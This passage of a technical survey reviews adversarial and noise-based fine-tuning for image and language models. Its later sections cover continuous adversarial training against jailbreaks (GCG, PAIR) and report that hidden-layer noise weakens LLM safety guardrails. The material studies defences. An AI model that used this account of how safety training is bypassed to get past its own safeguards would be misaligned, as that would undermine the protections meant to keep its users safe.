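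The schedule always improved clean accuracy, but at 4/255 the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a measure they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule scored higher on this measure in all 30 combinations, at both targets. The measure suits settings where attacks vary in size, but an attacker free to use the full budget would normally do so.

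A model that has already learned the task can still fail if the budget rises too abruptly. When the budget for the Swin-B on cars jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, clean accuracy collapsed and finished at 1.9%. Such a jump gives a steep model a very high adversarial loss, and the resulting updates can destroy what it has learned. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who also started from an ordinary Swin-B, similarly phased in their gradient penalty over several epochs. The timing also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy on cars, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the standard schedule.

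### What the schedule cannot replace

An ordinary ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the schedule roughly matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned with a fixed budget. But its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 24 points lower on aircraft (38.0% against 62.0%), 11 points lower on cars and 6 points lower on Caltech-256. Fine-tuning on these tasks did not make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining.

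One clear exception was a ConvNeXt from CLIP, pretrained on about two billion captioned images. After scheduled training, it had 74.1% robust accuracy on cars, against 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt. With a fixed budget, the same CLIP model had only 2.8% clean accuracy. Hua and colleagues had concluded from fixed-budget training that larger ordinary pretraining is no substitute for robust pretraining. The car result suggests that this conclusion depends partly on the training recipe. Ngnawé and colleagues studied only full fine-tuning, so it is not yet known whether a schedule would also help with LoRA or adapters.

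### One-step attacks in fine-tuning

Starting from a robust model can also reduce the compute needed for adversarial fine-tuning, because it allows training with FGSM. When a model is trained from scratch, FGSM often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses, as Wong and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that FGSM is much more stable when used to fine-tune a robust model.

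The experiments started from transformers pretrained to be robust to perturbations of 4/255, and compared fine-tuning with FGSM to fine-tuning with seven-step PGD. The table shows where FGSM training failed for a Swin-B on Caltech-256. The last two columns give each method's highest accuracy under ten-step PGD at 16/255.

| Method | Stable at | Overfits or fails at | FGSM training, 16/255 | PGD training, 16/255 |
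|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8/255 | 12/255 | 24.45% | 34.45% |
| Adapters | 12/255 | 16/255 | 26.87% | 37.14% |
| Bias tuning | 16/255 | 24/255 | 24.14% | 35.36% |
| Linear probing | 32/255 | not reached | 27.23% | 31.07% |

Zhao and Bagchi think that training fewer parameters helps because the features can change less. A frozen network keeps its nearly straight loss surface from pretraining, where one gradient step finds almost the strongest attack. At 16/255, bias tuning with FGSM did not collapse, but it still scored 11 points lower than with PGD because FGSM was a weaker training attack.

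At the usual budgets, training with either attack gave similar results. On the Swin-B, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, robust accuracy with FGSM was 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and training took about a quarter of the time. Full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, for example, took 231 minutes instead of 810. The gap was also small under AutoAttack on the dog and flower datasets, averaging at most 0.5 points. GradAlign, a term that keeps nearby input gradients pointing the same way and prevents collapse in training from scratch, added 51% to the training time without improving average robustness.

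The comparison with training from scratch is less controlled. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, and it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is closer in architecture. It started from ordinary pretraining and collapsed under FGSM at 4/255, which fits the view that the robust start provides the stability. But it was trained on all of ImageNet, so there were also many more updates during which it could collapse.

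### Conflicting weight gradients

Some methods train on clean and attacked images together, using a loss with two terms. The clean term is the cross-entropy on the original image. The adversarial term measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024) compared the weight gradients of the two terms in the feature extractor, the part of the network before the final classifier. On a dataset of textures, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was negative throughout training, at roughly −0.3 to −0.55.

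Suppose the clean and adversarial gradients each have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A descent step along their sum lowers each term half as fast as a step along that term's own gradient. If the adversarial gradient is three times as long, the combined step raises the clean loss.

Xu and colleagues argue that this conflict makes training unstable and limits robustness, but a negative cosine alone is weak evidence for that claim. At a minimum of the combined loss, the total gradients of the two weighted terms cancel exactly, so their cosine is −1 even though training has succeeded. Xu and colleagues averaged the cosine over individual images, where the gradients need not cancel exactly, but some opposition is still normal when two objectives conflict.

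AutoLoRa separates the two goals with a temporary LoRA branch. Clean images pass through the feature extractor with the branch added, and their loss updates the branch but not the extractor's weights. Attacked images pass through the extractor alone, and their loss updates its weights. This adversarial loss also pulls the output for each attacked image towards the branch's output for the clean one, so the extractor still learns from clean images indirectly. As clean accuracy rises, AutoLoRa shifts emphasis from the clean loss to the adversarial loss, much as Epsilon-Scheduling moves from clean images to attacked ones. It discards the branch after training.

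The separation did not remove the trade-off. In published results that Hua and colleagues collected for a robust ResNet-50, AutoLoRa averaged 39.32% accuracy under PGD and 69.62% on clean images, while the earlier method TWINS averaged 36.41% and 74.38%.

### Weight norms and batch normalisation

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changes the size of the weight gradients. It applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the current batch of images. If all the weights feeding a feature double, the normalised feature stays the same and so does the loss, but the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights halves. A training step is then a quarter as large relative to the weights, so training slows as the weights grow.

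TWINS runs two copies of the network that share weights. One normalises features with the statistics of the current batch, and the other uses the means and standard deviations stored from robust pretraining. Each copy processes half of every batch of attacked images. In the copy with stored statistics, doubling the weights changes the output, which breaks the link between weight size and gradient size. After training, only the first copy remains.

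On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, this made the weight gradients substantially larger without making them much more erratic. Across five datasets, TWINS raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and average robust accuracy by 1.21 points over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training, from 2.43 to 0.83 points. The stored statistics contributed too, since replacing them with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 gave worse results, though still better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets.

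AutoLoRa and TWINS both change how training updates the weights, rather than aiming to lower the input gradient. In the batch-normalisation example, doubling the weights halves the weight gradient but leaves the input gradient unchanged, because the network still computes the same function. TWINS improves robustness while making weight gradients larger. In both methods, any flattening of the loss around an image has to come from the adversarial examples used in training.

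### The trade-off during ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured how robustness changes during fine-tuning without adversarial examples in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an ordinary ViT-B with seven strategies on six datasets, using five to test robustness to adversarial attacks and one to test robustness to changes in image style. The attack was 15-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget that Hua and colleagues used.

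On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% as training continued. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first adapts its general features to the task, then gains further accuracy from details that an attacker can easily change.

To compare strategies, they recorded both accuracies throughout training and kept the points that no other point beat on both. They summarised the trade-off by the area under the resulting curve, where larger is better. Besides the familiar strategies, they tested Compacter, a version of adapters with fewer parameters, and (IA)³, which multiplies features by trainable factors.

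| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

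Bias tuning did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter did best on the other three datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that bias tuning suits simple tasks and that complex tasks benefit from changes around the attention layers. The evidence for the claim about complex tasks is weak. Compacter beat bias tuning by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and LoRA and adapters, which also make changes around the attention layers, did worse than bias tuning on all five. Their abstract reports Compacter as 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the areas in the table put it 24% above on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above on the dogs dataset.

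Changes in image style did not produce the same trade-off. Li and colleagues used DomainNet, a dataset with images of the same kinds of object in different styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained on one style and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning did best, averaging 73%, and linear probing did worst, at 61%.

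## Noise and adversarial perturbations in language-model fine-tuning

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or words in a text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training can add random noise to these numbers, or adversarial perturbations computed from the gradient of the loss, as it can with pixels. However, most of the altered embeddings do not correspond to any text.

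### Embeddings and edits

Let E(a) be the embedding of token a, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it. To first order, replacing a with another token b changes the loss by g·(E(b) − E(a)). Training usually considers all changes to E(a) up to some size ε, which form a ball around it. Every point in such a ball around an image is another valid image, apart from rounding and the limits of the pixel range, but a small ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token. The edits available to an attacker then lie outside the ball.

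For example, suppose embeddings have 768 numbers and training can change each by up to 0.0001. The furthest point in the ball is 0.0001 × √768, or about 0.0028, from the original embedding. If the nearest useful replacement is at a distance of 1, it is about 360 times further away. Training inside the ball can still help by making g smaller, which reduces the first-order effect of the replacement. But a curvature term grows by a factor of about 130,000 over that distance, so a flat loss inside the ball is weak evidence about the replacement.

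Spelling changes cause a further problem because they can change how a word is split into tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of "reactivate", which is a single token. Swapping two letters produces "reactviate", which the tokenizer splits into "react", "via" and "te". Their embeddings are very different from the original token's, and the sentence is now two tokens longer, so no small shift of the original embeddings can reproduce the misspelling.

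### Noise stability regularisation for BERT

An early use of feature noise in language models was to make fine-tuning more reliable, rather than to defend against attacks. Developers often fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences. With only a few thousand training examples, its accuracy can vary a lot with the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classifier.

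In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) added noise to individual layers of BERT, scaling its norm to 5% of that of the layer's output. The effect of the noise shrank quickly in the lower layers but fluctuated in the higher ones. More accurate models were usually less sensitive to the noise in the higher layers. Their method, Layer-wise Noise Stability Regularization (LNSR), therefore penalises this sensitivity during fine-tuning.

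The program adds Gaussian noise η to the input xᵇ of layer b, runs the network with and without the noise, and compares the outputs of every layer from b to the last layer, L. The penalty is

Σᵣ λᵣ ‖fᵣ(xᵇ + η) − fᵣ(xᵇ)‖², for r = b, …, L,

where fᵣ is the part of the network from layer b to layer r. In the main experiments, the noise entered at the first layer and every weight λᵣ was 1. The penalty then covered the whole stack of layers above the embeddings.

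Hua and colleagues justify the penalty with the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope between any two inputs. The squared change in output divided by ‖η‖² is the squared slope between xᵇ and xᵇ + η, so lowering the penalty for a given η lowers that slope. But the slope in a random direction can be far below the steepest one, as with random changes to pixels. For small noise, LNSR mainly penalises the squared entries of the Jacobian, like other penalties on the difference between noisy and clean outputs.

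The tests used BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, on four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples each. The table gives average scores over 25 random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Noise without the penalty | LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 70.13 (1.84) | 70.62 (1.56) | 73.31 (1.55) |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.57 (0.92) | 87.95 (0.83) | 88.50 (0.56) |
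| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 61.56 (1.34) | 60.18 (1.58) | 63.35 (1.05) |
| Similarity of meaning (STS-B) | 89.38 (0.53) | 89.34 (0.51) | 90.23 (0.31) |

LNSR improved the average and reduced the variation between seeds on all four tasks, while training on noisy features without the penalty improved the average on only two. On RTE, LNSR cut the gap between training and evaluation accuracy from 25.8 to 17.4 points, though about five points of that reduction came from lower training accuracy. SMART, which looks for the small perturbation that changes the output most, scored between 0.1 and 1.1 points below LNSR.

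Hua and colleagues did not attack their models, so these results support claims about stability across seeds and accuracy on new, unaltered text, but not about adversarial robustness. A model can reach the same accuracy with every seed and still fail on a well-chosen edit to its input.

In an extended version, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) restrict the noise to directions from an example towards its nearest neighbours. They reason that ordinary Gaussian noise usually moves an embedding away from anything real text would produce. The restriction brings the noise closer to natural variation, but the directions still do not depend on the loss. They also report gains on question answering and on text from domains not used in training.

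### SDBN

Cohen and colleagues replace random noise with adversarial perturbations and combine them with fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, adapters and bias tuning. Their method, SDBN (short for "Small Data, Big Noise"), minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(E(x) + δ), y) ],

where E(x) contains the embeddings of all the tokens in x, f_θ is the rest of the network and θ is its trainable part. SDBN approximates the maximum with a single FGSM step and updates θ only on the perturbed embeddings. Training starts with three ordinary epochs. On one graphics card, SDBN increased the time per batch with LoRA from 116 to 163 milliseconds.

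SDBN improved accuracy on clean text most when training data were scarce. The main test dataset, Banking77, contains customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 types of request. SDBN raised the clean accuracy of BERT with LoRA from 36.29% to 43.30% when the model was trained on 5% of the data, but only from 91.56% to 91.77% when it was trained on all of it.

Cohen and colleagues then tested DeBERTa-v3, a later model of the same kind, on questions with randomly replaced, deleted or swapped words. When they trained it on a small part of Banking77, adding SDBN to LoRA raised accuracy by 17.1 to 18.8 points on the altered questions and by 23.6 points on the clean ones, so the gap between the two widened. The same happened when they added SDBN to bias tuning and adapters. SDBN seems mainly to have helped these models learn the task from few examples, which also improved their answers to altered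 questions.

SDBN improved full fine-tuning by at most 1.3 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused and that full fine-tuning overfits the perturbed examples. They report only the gains for this comparison, not the starting accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have had less room to improve.

Accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation size, ε. For BERT with LoRA and 1,000 training examples, it was 72.86% at ε = 0.0001, 63.03% at 0.001 and 4.41% at 0.01. Cohen and colleagues chose 0.0001 from this comparison and reported the same 72.86% in their main results, against 66.42% for plain LoRA. Because they used the same score to choose ε and to measure the gain, the reported improvement of six points is probably somewhat too high.

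### Which layer to perturb

Cohen and colleagues also compared perturbations at different depths of BERT, again with LoRA and 1,000 examples from Banking77.

| Perturbed layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 57.64% |
| Encoder layer 1 | 6.71% |
| Encoder layer 5 | 6.17% |
| Encoder layer 10 | 6.32% |

Their explanation is that a change to the embeddings can resemble a meaningful edit, such as a swapped word, while a change deeper in the network may produce features that no sentence could cause. This does not explain why perturbing layer 1, directly above the embeddings, did as badly as perturbing layer 10.

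The perturbations at the encoder layers may have been too large. Cohen and colleagues do not state which ε they used there, and too large an ε at the embeddings also reduced accuracy to a few per cent. Even the best result in the table is about nine points below plain LoRA with a similar amount of data, and 15 below SDBN's own main result. The embedding layer clearly did best in this experiment, but the results do not show that perturbing hidden layers always fails. LNSR, for example, improved BERT wherever noise was added, although it used random noise and a different penalty.

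### Edits that break tokens

The embedding ball gave almost no protection against spelling changes. Cohen and colleagues therefore developed a variant, SDBN-h, that trains on real character edits. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Choose one type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters.
2. Apply that edit at every possible position in the text x, to give a set of variants z.
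3. Choose the variant with the largest g·(E(z) − E(x)), using the gradient g at the original text.
4. Train the model on that variant.

SDBN-h trains on such variants for part of each batch and on perturbed embeddings for the rest. Selecting a variant requires no extra gradient, but it relies on a linear estimate of the loss over distances where the loss may curve a lot.

The test used BLESS, a dataset of word pairs labelled by how their meanings are related. The model was DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA, trained on 1,000 clean examples. NEFTune, included for comparison, adds random noise to the embeddings.

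| Method | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| NEFTune | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
| SDBN | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| SDBN-h | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

SDBN did no better than random noise here, while SDBN-h gained 4.0 to 6.0 points over plain LoRA. But SDBN-h was trained on the same types of edit that appear in the test. Cohen and colleagues did not compare it with training on randomly placed edits of those types, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gradient-based choice.

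The embedding ball was less effective for tasks where the model writes an answer, so these tasks used another variant, SDBN-p. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of each training example, and the model is trained on the version with the highest loss. This requires a forward pass for each version but no linear estimate. With 200 training examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, SDBN-p raised the share of exactly correct answers from Qwen-2.5-7B from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean text and from 47.4% to 69.0% on text with typing errors. The extra text from a much stronger model may account for part of the gain, since clean accuracy rose so much.

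All these tests apply random or preset changes to the text. An attacker could instead try every single-letter edit and submit one that causes an error, so accuracy under such an attack would probably be lower than these figures.

### Continuous adversarial training

Developers also use embedding perturbations to defend chat models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Training directly on jailbreaks takes a lot of compute because finding each one requires a long search through possible texts. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on the embeddings instead.

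For each harmful request x, the training data contain a harmful answer y and a safe answer ỹ. PGD finds the perturbation δ that makes y most likely, with each token's embedding moving by at most ε in ℓ2 length. The training loss is then

−α·log[ p(ỹ | E(x) + δ) / p(y | E(x) + δ) ] − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary instruction and its answer, and α sets the weight of the safety term. The last term is there to keep the model useful.

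In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why perturbing embeddings during training should protect against changes to the input. They study a simplified transformer, with linear attention and an embedding matrix W, on a regression task. Each prompt contains N numerical examples with their answers, all generated by the same linear rule, and the model must predict the answer to one more input. The attacker can move the last M examples by up to ρ each. Training perturbs the embeddings of all the examples by up to ε.

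Let σᵢ be the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

If the singular values stay the same, a larger training perturbation ε lowers this bound. The theorem therefore links training in embedding space to robustness to input changes. It applies to a model that minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, starts from particular initial weights and has embeddings with no more dimensions than the input.

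The bound does not guarantee that larger perturbations make a better model, as Fu and Wang's solution shows in one dimension. If the embedding multiplies its input by w, the inputs have variance 1, and there are many examples, the trained model predicts w²/(w² + ε²) times the correct answer. For w = 1 and ε = 1, every prediction is half the correct answer. As ε grows, all predictions approach zero, which makes the model insensitive to attack but useless. This error does not appear explicitly in the bound because it is part of the O(1) term.

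In the formula, larger embeddings also reduce the effect of a fixed perturbation, just as larger features reduce the effect of additive noise. With w = 10 and ε = 1, the factor is 0.99, so training with the perturbation hardly changes the model. The attacker in the theorem makes small continuous changes to numbers, which resemble pixel changes much more than a rewritten prompt. The theorem therefore supports a possible explanation of CAT but does not bound the success of jailbreaks.

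Because the bound depends on the singular values, Fu and Wang add a penalty on the spread of these values, β·Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their mean. They call the result ER-CAT. The penalty discourages unusually large or small values but does not limit their overall size. For example, it is zero when every singular value is 100.

They trained six chat models with ε = 0.05 and tested them on 100 harmful requests under six jailbreak methods. The table gives the success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. Usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

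| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
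| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods made GCG much less successful on every model, so training in embedding space protects against some attacks made of real tokens. It also made every model less useful. ER-CAT preserved far more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, but on Llama-3.1 it lost 16 points more than CAT and added little protection from GCG. On Vicuna, the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, rose from 7.8% with CAT to 16.0% with ER-CAT.

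Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance, but the new penalty may not be the reason. They also reduced α, the weight of the safety term, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. That reduction alone could make a model more useful and easier to attack, as happened with Vicuna. Raising β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen2.5, which also gives little reason to credit the penalty. Comparing CAT and ER-CAT at the same α would separate the effects of the two changes.

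### Random perturbations in hidden layers

Safety training can also fail when something disturbs a model's hidden features, even if the prompt stays the same. Shahani and Scheutz (2025) report in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no added resistance to noise in these features, but they inferred this from a model fine-tuned on mathematics.

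*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), which aims to reduce the weakness by training on disturbed features. Where a random perturbation at some layer had previously made a model's answer to a request unsafe, LAPT adds a random vector to the features at that layer and trains the model, with cross-entropy, to give its original response anyway. The vector is not computed from a gradient, despite the word "adversarial" in the name. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the features it disturbs, so enlarging the features does not reduce its relative effect.

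Training lasted only 20 steps. Gu and colleagues then averaged the new weights with the original ones,

θ = (1 − w)·θ_original + w·θ_trained,

and chose w so that accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, stayed within 0.05 of its original value. A smaller w restores more of the original model's abilities but also undoes more of the robustness training.

The table shows how often perturbations led to unsafe answers on held-out cases, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. It also gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figure before LAPT, then the figure after it.

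| Model | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 → 0.18 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.57 → 0.22 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.29 → 0.09 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 → 0.28 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.78 |

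Unsafe answers became less common in all six models, though only slightly in the last. Gu and colleagues used CommonsenseQA to choose w, so GSM8K is the better check on lost ability. GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.05 in five models and rose in the other.

The experiment shows that training with perturbed hidden layers can work without ruining a model, in contrast to Cohen and colleagues' results for BERT. But the tests used the same kind of random perturbation as training, so they do not show that the model resists perturbations chosen with a gradient.
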